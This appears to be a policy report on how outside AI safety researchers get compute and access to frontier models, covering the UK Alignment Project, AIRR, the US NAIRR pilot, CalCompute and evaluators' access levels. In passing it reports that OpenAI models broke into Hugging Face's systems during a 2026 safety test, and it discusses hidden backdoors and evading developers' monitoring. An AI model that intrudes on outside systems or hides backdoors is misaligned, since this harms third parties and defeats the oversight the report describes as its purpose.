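The fund spans several governments because each partner can contribute on its own terms. At the launch, the British government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to offer grants, cloud compute or investment in start-ups. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the British government may issue their own grant agreements. A foreign agency can therefore support a project that the institute has already vetted. Its only binding commitment may be a contract with the organisation that hosts the research.

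Australia's AI safety institute joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller funders. Their contributions raised the fund's total from £15 million to £27 million in under seven months, which is less time than governments would probably need to negotiate a treaty.

The published rules don't commit any partner to a second round, so leaving is presumably as easy as joining. The rules also don't show what most partners gave to the first round, and the two press releases give amounts only for OpenAI's money and AWS's credits. A government institute runs the fund, but the share that came from governments is unknown.

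### OpenAI's 7.5 million dollars

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the fund. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money only lets the fund support more of the projects that reviewers have already vetted, and neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one. At the average grant, that would be perhaps 12 more projects. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that joined the coalition at the same time, helps administer the money.

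The dates are good evidence for OpenAI's claim. The institute published its criteria and priorities in July 2025 and closed applications in September, five months before OpenAI announced its grant, so researchers who wrote those proposals had no reason to please OpenAI in particular. The rules also support the claim, because every successful application had to pass all five of the institute's criteria. A funder's own scoring couldn't get a failing project accepted, though it could presumably favour one passing project over another.

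This right to score applications is also the main reason for doubt. OpenAI says it didn't influence the process, but the rules would have allowed it to. The grant agreement isn't public, and the announcements don't show which funder paid for which project. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI saw the list of candidates before committing its money or asked for its share to go to particular topics. The institute could resolve most of these doubts by publishing the funder of each project.

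Some of the fund's advisers have other interests in it. Zico Kolter, the OpenAI board member, was on the advisory board from the start. Bengio is also an adviser, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won an award. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which matters more to the final portfolio than any single award. This doesn't mean that either of them had a say in individual awards. The institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and in a small field it would be hard to find good advisers with no such ties. But the announcement of LawZero's award names Bengio as its founder without mentioning that he advises the fund or how the institute handled the connection.

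OpenAI's argument for the grant could also affect what outsiders study. The company says that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders' strength is in conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work that may not fit any company's plans. This fairly describes who can do what today, but it treats the gap in model access as fixed. If funders plan on that basis, outsiders will get grants for theory while experiments on the strongest models stay with the companies that sell them.

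The institute is in an awkward position because it tests OpenAI's models and runs a fund that OpenAI helps pay for. OpenAI has little financial influence over it, since the fund's money goes to outside researchers and the institute has large public funding. The institute probably depends on OpenAI more for access to its models than for money.

### A public machine and its queue

Isambard-AI, run by the University of Bristol, is the biggest machine in the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the government's set of public computers for AI. Each of its 5,448 Nvidia GH200 units combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip of the H100's generation. Running nonstop, the units would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 300 times as many chips at the end of 2025.

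The other AIRR machine is at the University of Cambridge. Until recently it was Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel chips. In October 2026 UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith, a new machine built with AMD and Dell, in its guidance *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Researchers apply through routes that differ mainly in how much compute they offer.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Chips running throughout |
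|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK-based researchers | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 4.6 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK firms developing products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9.1 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | UK-based teams | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | UK-based researchers and developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 320 |

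Gateway is the quickest route. UKRI estimates that a successful applicant waits one month from submission to access, and it allocates time every two weeks. A member of staff gives each application a light review and places it in one of three tiers. The top tier gets time first, with priority for people who haven't used the machines before. If there isn't enough time for everyone in a tier, UKRI partly randomises the choice. When staff can't really tell from a brief review whether the twentieth proposal is better than the thirtieth, a lottery is quicker than a committee and less open to favouritism.

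The compute in a Gateway award would cost about $27,000 to rent at $2.74 per GPU-hour. That is roughly 60 percent of the compute a company fellow can rent in three months, and the award doesn't include the salary a fellow receives. The training run described at the start took about 5,300 GPU-hours, so one award covers that run but not a second one as a control. A researcher who has used more than 90 percent of the award can ask for another 50 percent, which would cover both. These awards are large enough for most interpretability work on open-weight models.

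The much larger *AI open access call* used distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another. Each applicant received up to five rival proposals to score, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their own application. To remove the incentive to mark rivals down, the organisers split applicants into pools so that nobody's scores could affect the ranking of their own proposal. Applications closed on 17 July 2026 and the first projects could start on 24 August, 38 days later. That is very fast for awards worth up to $3.8 million at the same rental price, and using applicants as reviewers may have helped because they were available at short notice.

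The call required applicants to show that they had used AI chips before and that their research could progress only with more of them. Under the earlier Innovator route, UKRI similarly treated the first month as a trial for teams that hadn't already used a smaller award. A safety researcher who hadn't used AI chips before would therefore have to start with Gateway. A university group that needs more than a Gateway award has to wait for the next large call.

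All AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country, according to the overview *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, so an economist at Yale could win money from the Alignment Project but couldn't use Gateway to run the experiments. The rules are also stricter for charities and firms than for universities. For industrial research, the donated compute can make up at most 70 percent of a small organisation's eligible project costs. A small safety non-profit doing such a project with compute worth $27,400 would have to cover nearly $12,000 in other project costs.

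### Where safety research stands in the queue

The largest AIRR calls give no priority to safety. The open access call listed its priorities as engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. An earlier call for 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours per project, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, had similar priorities. A safety researcher could apply under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools, but would compete against projects closer to what the government asked for.

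Gateway is more open to safety research. Its examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist attacks and can explain their decisions, which covers much of the field. But reviewers also ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions or other policy priorities. An interpretability researcher would have to connect the internals of a language model to something like defence or safer streets, which is possible but doesn't improve the science.

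In evidence to the government's *Future of compute review*, a group of AI governance experts recommended more compute for academics, especially those working on beneficial uses of AI and on AI safety and security, and better access to trained models through APIs. The government has since built national computers, and the Alignment Project offers API credits to its winners. But the main public calls for computing-time applications don't reserve any time for safety.

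The institute may have a reserved share of Isambard-AI. A slide from the *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) lists a share for the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, beside those of the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, which houses the machine. The slide doesn't give the size of the share. One percent of the machine would be about 477,000 GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 48 Gateway awards. The government's 2026 overview of AIRR doesn't mention a share for the institute, so the plan may have changed. If it still exists, the share is the clearest case of British public compute set aside for safety work. The government could easily publish its size without revealing how the institute uses it.

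Public priorities can also favour start-ups. Firms backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can get up to 1 million GPU-hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Eight full awards would use as much time as the whole open access call. A related call for university researchers, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, was open to fundamental AI research and work on defence and national security, which left some room for safety projects.

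The government plans to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 and has committed an extra £1 billion to it. Twentyfold growth over the five years from January 2025 is 82 percent a year. If the world's AI compute kept tripling every year, it would grow 243-fold over the same period, and AIRR's share of it would fall to about a twelfth of what it was. That share matters for safety experiments that have to keep up with the size of frontier models, though researchers with small projects will care more about the length of the queue.

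### Law, ministers and the budget

No law entitles safety researchers to compute under either scheme. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 applies to both and limits what the government can give. An organisation that sells goods or services may be ineligible for an Alignment Project grant if it has received more than £315,000 of this kind of aid over three financial years. Universities and non-profits are generally exempt. Parliament created UKRI by an act of 2017, so ministers can't abolish it on their own, but the act doesn't require UKRI to run a supercomputer or help safety researchers.

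Once researchers have an award, they depend mainly on its terms. Alignment Project winners have a signed agreement with milestones and payment rules, which protects them better than a public announcement would. AIRR users have less protection, because the organisers of the open access call reserve the right to pause a project's access for high-priority projects and urgent national requirements. The organisers do promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. This clause could give safety researchers immediate access in an emergency involving AI, but at other times they could lose access to other projects.

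Ministers can also reorganise the bodies that run both schemes. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute and paid for AIRR. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, while science policy went to a new business department that now helps UKRI allocate AIRR time. Different departments now oversee the fund for safety researchers and the machine they might use, although one minister, Kanishka Narayan, works across both. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warns that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. But the institute is now closer to the prime minister, which may help it get money or quick decisions.

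The Alignment Project has already lost a promised funding round. In February 2026 the institute said that applications would reopen in the summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated this. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. It gave no reason. The reorganisation may have played a part, but a simpler explanation is that the first round used all the money. In February the government described the £27 million as available for research, with a second round to come, but the institute's website now reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million.

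The budget of 28 October 2026 included an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the budget also included £165 million for a new biosecurity initiative, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in model credits and access. The full £200 million would be more than seven times the size of the whole Alignment Project, although credits cost a company less than their face value. At Anthropic's average ratio of revenue to serving costs in early 2026, £200 million of credits would cost about £29 million to serve.

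The institute could repeat the first round of the Alignment Project with less than a quarter of its new funding. But none of the main items techUK lists is for the Alignment Project or AIRR, and the institute must also pay for its own staff and model testing.

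## Public research computing in the United States: the NAIRR pilot and CalCompute

American researchers can apply through a single public scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), for time on government-funded computers and for chips, software and models that companies donate. NAIRR began as a two-year pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's academic science. It has supported more than 800 research projects without the law or budget its designers wanted. California instead began with a 2025 law that describes a public computing cluster called CalCompute and who should design it, but provides no money for it.

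### A 2.6-billion-dollar plan

A federal task force published the design for NAIRR in January 2023. Researchers would use one portal to reach a mix of federal computers and data. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calls this model cooperative stewardship. The task force estimated a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion of that was for computers, data and other resources, provided in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the machines current. If spent entirely on renting chips at $2.74 per chip-hour, the $2.25 billion would keep about 15,600 H100s running for the six years.

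Congress didn't provide the money for the NAIRR. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days (NSF, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*), and the agency put one together from existing computers and donations. According to insideHPC's *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024), the pilot would initially support research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, along with uses of AI in healthcare and in environmental and infrastructure sustainability. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the pilot continued.

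### Chips from universities, models from companies

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a January 2026 guide for applicants by Dahan, Michael and colleagues, lists five university computers with a total of 1,360 H100-generation chips. Britain's Isambard-AI has four times as many, though the United States has about five times as many people as Britain. The guide also lists hundreds of older chips and some experimental ones.

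NAIRR shares some of these machines with ACCESS, NSF's ordinary route to academic supercomputers. Even if NAIRR had all 1,360 newer chips and divided them equally among 300 projects a year, roughly its pace so far, each project would get four or five, which is close to what academics already have. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

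Companies supply much of the rest. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted 26 industry and non-profit partners contributing in kind. By the end of March 2025, 266 projects were using resources from federal agencies and 172 were using resources from industry; some used both. The largest computing awards involved industry or the Department of Energy. Antypas, who directed the NSF office in charge, thought the partnership was very advantageous because it offered much more variety than a purely public scheme could. For safety researchers, the most useful donations are probably hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which no government computer can replace, however large.

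Donated compute can also become unavailable. In January 2026 the guide listed six cloud providers and marked three, Nvidia, Amazon and Google, as "On Pause". Projects may have used up what those three had promised. *NAIRR Program*, an earlier call for proposals from ALCF, a federal computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, warned applicants that some resources would leave the pilot once projects had claimed them all.

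### A three-page application

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a change to the training data makes a model less likely to deceive people. She plans three training runs with the change and three without it. Each run takes about 5,300 H100-hours, as in the earlier example, so the experiment needs about 31,800 H100-hours. That is equivalent to running 3.6 chips for a year, and renting the time would cost about $87,000.

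A researcher qualifies for the NAIRR pilot if she and her collaborators work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Only a few of the machines have citizenship requirements. Universities, non-profits and public bodies are eligible, as are start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. The 2024 call required an institutional email address, so an independent safety researcher would have needed a host organisation.

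She then chooses a route. The times below come from Dahan and colleagues. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) reports that the main research process was the same in June 2026.

| Route | Meant for | Application | Decision | Time to use the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-Up | Testing code and estimating needs on one resource | Online form and an optional page | Within 2 weeks | Up to 3 months |
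| Research | Most research projects | About 3 pages | Within 3 months | 12 months |
| Classroom | Courses and training | About 3 pages | Similar to Research | Not stated separately |
| Deep Partnerships | Joint projects with a provider | Similar to Research | Varies | Varies |

A research proposal to the NAIRR pilot is mainly an estimate of the resources a project needs. The guide advises applicants to show their calculations and warns against the language of ordinary grant proposals. Awards have no standard size, so applicants request an amount in units that suit the resource, such as GPU-hours, terabytes, tokens or dollars, and explain how they calculated it. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. They consider its fit with the pilot's focus areas, the team's readiness and experience, the feasibility of the method, the need for these particular resources,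 and the justification for the estimate. Researchers who have never run a large job can use a Start-Up award to collect evidence for their estimate.

After the review, a committee matches successful proposals to machines. Every provider, including the companies, has a representative on the committee, which can change the amount or offer a different resource. Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can request that the outside partners not see their proposal. This doesn't help a researcher who wants to use OpenAI credits to attack OpenAI's safeguards, because OpenAI may learn about the plan before the work begins.

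Setup on the machine takes another one to three weeks after an award, so the whole process can take about 16 weeks. In 2024 the pilot promised a decision by the end of the month on applications received by the 15th. The official timeline is now longer, though many applicants may hear in less than three months. Antypas noted, as one lesson of the first year, that access might need to be faster and more interactive. The period between an award and its first use is also poorly documented across academic programmes, and NAIRR was one of the ten in Lavinda's survey.

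Projects can now run for up to twelve months. The guide doesn't describe a renewal procedure, so a researcher who needs longer presumably has to write a new proposal. For the first call, the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* told applicants to plan for six months and referred longer projects to other schemes. Recipients must make their results openly available, and the pilot lists their names and allocations on its website.

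### How many got in, and how many work on safety

By April 2025 NSF had received more than 600 requests for the NAIRR pilot and approved 350 projects, according to Antypas, a success rate of at most 58 percent. By comparison, the Alignment Project in Britain funded about 8 percent of applications, and NSF funded 19 percent of ordinary grant proposals in the 2025 fiscal year. NAIRR awards are easier to get partly because they offer less and don't cover salaries.

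The ratio of 1.7 is a poor measure of how far demand exceeds supply. Some of the 600 requests were probably still under review. A project that asked for 100,000 GPU-hours and received 20,000 would count as a success. Researchers who need thousands of chips at once have little reason to apply. Total hours requested and granted would be far more informative, and NSF must have both figures.

By September 2026 the number of research projects had passed 800, according to NSF. These totals don't separate out safety research. Antypas broke down computing time by field of science, but a project on deceptive models would probably be counted under computer science, along with projects on faster chips and better translation.

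The pilot has given awards to some safety researchers. One of the four projects Antypas highlighted studied how to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. At the University of Utah, one of five research allocations went to Daniel Brown's project on detecting misalignment in language models. One campus is too small a sample for a national estimate. The pilot publishes its awards, so someone could sort all 800 or so into safety and other research in a few days, but they would face the same arguments about how to classify mixed work that Anthropic faces with its chips.

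The priority given to safety has changed. The May 2024 call had 13 focus areas, including research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy". In 2026, after a change of administration, there were six, and the closest one combined AI methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust". The new wording suits interpretability research, but research on whether AI agents would resist shutdown is harder to fit under it. Reviewers may also consider projects outside the focus areas as a secondary matter.

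### Spending a compute budget on someone else's model

Heim and Anderljung (2022), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, warned in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* that researchers would need more than chips. They predicted that companies would increasingly offer their best models only through an API. They recommended that NAIRR let researchers spend their compute budgets on such models, even when another organisation hosted them. They also wanted NAIRR to build its own platform for hosted models and look for ways to encourage companies to take part.

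Their argument was largely about cost. They estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had used about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of 20 tokens each. At 6 cents per thousand tokens, those 400,000 tokens cost $24. Training PaLM, a Google model from 2022, cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million. A public budget too small to train a model of that size could still pay for hundreds of studies of existing models.

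The pilot has adopted part of this idea, though not necessarily because of GovAI's advice. Researchers can request tokens or credits from providers including Anthropic, OpenAI and two companies that run models on their own specialised chips. They apply for particular resources and the matching committee decides, so they don't have a general budget that they can move between chips and models as a project develops. The credits are also donations, which a company can stop offering, whereas under GovAI's proposal NAIRR would have paid for them.

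Heim and Anderljung wanted the platform to support fine-tuning and interpretability as well. NSF has funded something similar for open models, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets scientists examine and alter the internals of very large models without running them on their own machines. There is no public equivalent for closed models.

They also recommended more scrutiny for larger awards, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and could do more harm. The pilot varies the number of reviewers with the size and complexity of the request, but none of its six criteria covers the harm the resulting model could do. This gap hardly matters at today's award sizes, since an experiment like the one above is tiny by frontier standards, but it would matter a lot if Congress funded the task force's full design.

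### An operations centre without a law

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026). NSF had posted a call for a permanent operations centre in September 2025, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), but full proposals weren't due until 4 February 2026, and the pilot continued in the meantime. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that it had selected the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the award is $35 million over five years and that the operations centre will run a national portal, coordinate providers and support users.

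That comes to $7 million a year, while the 2023 task force estimated that the operator alone would need $55 million to $65 million. According to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary on a grants website, the money covers operations, management and coordination but not research or new infrastructure, so it can't buy chips. The centre will therefore make NAIRR easier to use, but the amount of computing still depends on other NSF budgets, other agencies and donors. In November, Allen and Taufer wrote that the centre was still defining how the permanent resource would work.

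In the United States, an authorising law sets up a programme and a separate appropriations law funds it. NAIRR's authorising bill is the CREATE AI Act. Axios (2024) reported that an earlier version had cleared committees in both chambers by September 2024, but it never became law. In June 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) still described NAIRR as neither fully authorised nor appropriated. A year later, the House Science Committee approved a new version by 29 votes to 0. The committee also adopted an amendment requiring NAIRR's resources to work together, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026). Hardly anyone in Congress seems to oppose the bill, but nearly two years after the first version cleared committee, the new one had only reached the same stage in the House.

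NSF's overall budget is the greater risk. The president requested about $4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, down from $8.75 billion the year before, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies. Congress has protected the agency so far. For 2026 it provided 124 percent more than the president requested, though still 3 percent less than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The operations centre costs less than a tenth of a percent of NSF's budget and could easily survive a 20 percent cut to that budget. The university computers behind it and ACCESS, whose current award ends in 2027, are more exposed.

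### CalCompute: a law waiting for money

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly concerns what frontier developers must disclose about safety. One section deals with CalCompute, a computing cluster first proposed in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The cluster's stated purpose is to advance AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable, particularly by supporting research that benefits the public and widening access to computing. It would include a fully owned and hosted cloud platform, unlike NAIRR's collection of borrowed and donated machines. The University of California would house the cluster if possible.

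The law gives the design work to a consortium of 14 people within the state's Government Operations Agency. Four come from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations and three from public-interest groups, and four are technical experts. Their plan should cover the cluster's cost, possible funding sources, governance, and how to choose which users and projects it supports. The agency must submit a report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. But the whole section of the law, including the requirements to appoint the consortium and write the report, takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

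There was some demand for such a scheme. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, records several public comments about researchers' lack of compute. Some pointed to Empire AI, New York's shared computing project for universities. The report treats the subject as outside its scope.

Legal authority without money is of very little use to a safety researcher who needs chips. NAIRR had neither a permanent law nor the budget its task force wanted, but it still delivered computing for more than two and a half years because NSF could draw on existing machines and persuade companies to contribute. CalCompute's law can't provide any GPU time by itself. In Utah, the state, its main university, a family foundation and two technology companies agreed to put $50 million over five years into a computer with 264 Nvidia H200 chips. In June 2026,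 Atkins and colleagues expected it to be fully running by the autumn.

A law can still make access more durable once a program exists. If the CREATE AI Act passed, NSF couldn't let NAIRR lapse because a pilot ended or a director lost interest, and supporters could ask for a specific sum every year. California's law gives CalCompute's supporters a similar starting point by stating its purpose and listing who should take part. But legislators in both places could stop the work without repealing the law by refusing to fund it. Contracts that pay for several years of operation in advance would probably protect researchers better than a permanent law with an annual budget.

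### What public allocation gets right

NAIRR's best feature is its transparency. It publishes its criteria, accepts applications from any eligible institution at any time, and lists awards on a website. Researchers don't need a mentor at a company or a donor who shares their views about when AGI will arrive. They can also criticise any company, at least if they use government machines. Applying takes only three pages of paperwork, which matters because, as Allen and Taufer point out, institutions with few administrators find it expensive just to compete for funding.

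Open rules don't guarantee broad use. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of users of NSF's national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures mostly predate the pilot, but its criteria could easily produce the same pattern, since teams with experience on large machines can more easily show that they are ready to use one. The Start-Up route should help broaden use.

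The delay is tolerable for a planned experiment but very bad for an urgent one, because a researcher who applied on the day a new frontier model was released could wait months for an account. The small awards are a harder problem, because changing the application process would not make them larger. Political changes are also a risk, since ministers in Britain and officials in Washington can both rewrite the priorities. FABBS mentions that the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, had recently been removed. Safety researchers would be unwise to rely on NAIRR alone, but the pilot is probably the fairest way for an American academic without connections to get a few chips for a year.

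### Should the users be in charge?

Garrido-Merchán raises a different objection, that even a fair public scheme gives its users no part in running it. He draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation canals. She found that lasting arrangements tended to share eight features, including clear boundaries, monitoring and cheap ways to settle disputes. The third on her list is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.

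By this standard, Garrido-Merchán rates NAIRR as strong on monitoring but short of real self-government, because administrators decide who is eligible and who gets what. He sees this as the difference between public provision and a true commons, not as a defect, and he finds that Europe's shared supercomputers fall equally short of self-government.

His point is more pressing because companies that donate resources have a representative on the pilot's matching committee, while the guide mentions no seat for users. Researchers peer-review one another's proposals, but under rules that others wrote. The new operations centre plans a user forum and feedback channels, where users will be able to comment on the rules but not vote on them.

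There are good reasons to hesitate before letting users write the rules. The farmers Ostrom studied maintained their own canals and depended on them for decades, while a NAIRR user has an account for a year and taxpayers cover most of the cost. Current users, who have mostly been at the best-equipped universities, would also be tempted to write rules that suit themselves. Safety researchers would be a small minority among people working on proteins, crops and climate, and might well do worse in a vote than under an agency that lists trust and security among its priorities.

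Electing a few users to the matching committee, with some seats for smaller institutions, would avoid most of these problems. They could object when a donor steers a project away from its own models, and they would know which delays ruin experiments. California's planned consortium goes further by including unions and public-interest groups, but only for the design stage. Unless its report recommends a lasting role for CalCompute's users, they would have no more say than NAIRR's users do.

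## Outside evaluators working with developers' unreleased models

Having more chips doesn't let a researcher study a model that exists only on its developer's machines. Until the developer publishes the weights or sells access, outsiders can examine the model only by agreement with the company, usually as evaluators. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies. Six people from METR, a non-profit evaluation organisation, now have nearly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk staff. OpenAI has narrower agreements with four organisations. Each company chose its own evaluators, and no law obliges either to keep them.

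### What an outside cluster can't run

If a public agency gave a safety group 100,000 chips, the group could train its own large model and study how deception arises in it. But the group still wouldn't know whether OpenAI's latest training run had rewarded deception, because the evidence is in OpenAI's training records and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The group also couldn't test whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, because that depends on software and logs that only OpenAI has.

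Evaluators used to concentrate on the weeks before a public release, when developers could still hold back a dangerous model, but that now looks late. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, as saying that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". If he is right, evaluators need access to models that developers may never release.

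### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies often mean different things by "access". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates it into what evaluators may do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have, and defines three levels of access, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an evaluator could find | Might suit |
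|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning or from a version without refusals | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A dangerous ability that appears when someone asks for it | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each output token, and retrain on the evaluator's data | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | An ability that appears too rarely to show up in a sample | Large jumps in capability |
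| AL3, white-box | Also see and change all activations and retrain in any way | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts never set off | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

AL2 lets an evaluator read token probabilities, which can reveal rare answers that repeated sampling would probably miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent, of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can read the token probabilities sees the 0.001 probability after a single query. Such rare answers matter because if a million customers asked the same question, about a thousand would get the dangerous answer.

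AL3 is most useful against backdoors. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger will almost never type it by chance, but may find traces of it inside the model. Charnock and colleagues think some backdoors would be very hard to detect from outputs alone, even with the full training data. So more access of one kind can't always make up for less of another.

Evaluators also need information to interpret and check their results. If a model fails a test, the evaluator needs to know whether it lacked the ability or was following an instruction in its system prompt, the standing text a company places before every conversation. In one earlier evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That was better than nothing, but full test reports would have let METR check for itself.

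The three levels are meant to match wording in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The code is clearer about time, and signatories should give evaluators at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. During a longer evaluation, however, the company may keep changing the model and release something different from what the evaluators tested.

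### Days instead of weeks

By July 2026, conditions had worsened for some evaluators. Testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days rather than weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model, with capped usage.

The example evaluation at the start of the report needed two billion tokens. If a connection had a hypothetical limit of one million tokens a minute, the evaluation would take 33 hours, or five and a half days if four organisations shared the connection equally. With a week of shared access, an evaluator could finish but wouldn't have time to repeat the evaluation after finding a mistake.

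The tests have also become more expensive. Longer tasks use more compute, and evaluators learn very little from an old test on which a model scores 95 percent. Chris Canal of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client had asked for a much harder cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, more than most of the grants described so far.

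Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks the short deadlines and limited connections both arise because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who complains in public about a one-week deadline may not be invited to test the next model. Evaluators do complain in private, and some describe the limits in their reports after a model's release. But because evaluators depend on the companies, one who reports no problem with access may have had none or may have decided not to mention it.

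### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with frontier developers to test models before release, but these are voluntary, so even a government institute can depend on a company's goodwill. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the company's work with both institutes for concrete improvements to its systems, including safeguards against biological misuse.

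The institutes have advantages that a charity lacks, such as staff who can handle classified information and budgets that don't come from the industry. But the testing agreements are voluntary, and the British institute got the same short week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Apollo Research did. Governments can also change what the institutes look for, as the US administration did in 2025 when it refocused CAISI on national security, including possible backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. That is a reasonable job for a government, but testing a Chinese model for backdoors doesn't show whether an American company's unreleased model deceives its developers.

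### The case for parity

Some safety researchers want more than occasional tests. They argue for model access parity, which means keeping the gap small between the models developers have and those available to outside safety groups, auditors and others working in the public interest. They point out that much safety research happens outside the companies. If AI systems increasingly do the research, people with older systems will fall behind, however good their ideas or large their budgets.

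The gap between staff and outside access could widen in several ways. A company might never release its best model, or release it only after months of internal use. Its safeguards might block legitimate research, as some researchers say has already happened to them with public models. Outsiders might also face price or usage limits that staff don't. Supporters of parity worry less about price, because philanthropists could pay large bills if companies sold access at cost. They worry more about models that outsiders can't buy at all.

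To show how much a delay could matter, supporters consider hypothetical future cases in which public models lag three or six months behind internal ones. According to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, the best internal AI in February 2029 would speed up software research 84-fold. Outsiders would get a ninefold speed-up from a model three months older and a 3.3-fold speed-up from one six months older.

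The forecast is very uncertain, and the supporters concede that the table probably overstates the gap, since outsiders do more conceptual and policy work, which AI speeds up less than it does programming. Even if the figure of 84 is wrong, a fixed delay sets outsiders back more when models improve faster, so a three-month wait that hardly mattered in 2024 could matter a great deal later.

Parity means more than an ordinary account for the newest model. Such an account is enough for a researcher who wants the model's help writing code, but not for one who wants to study the model itself.

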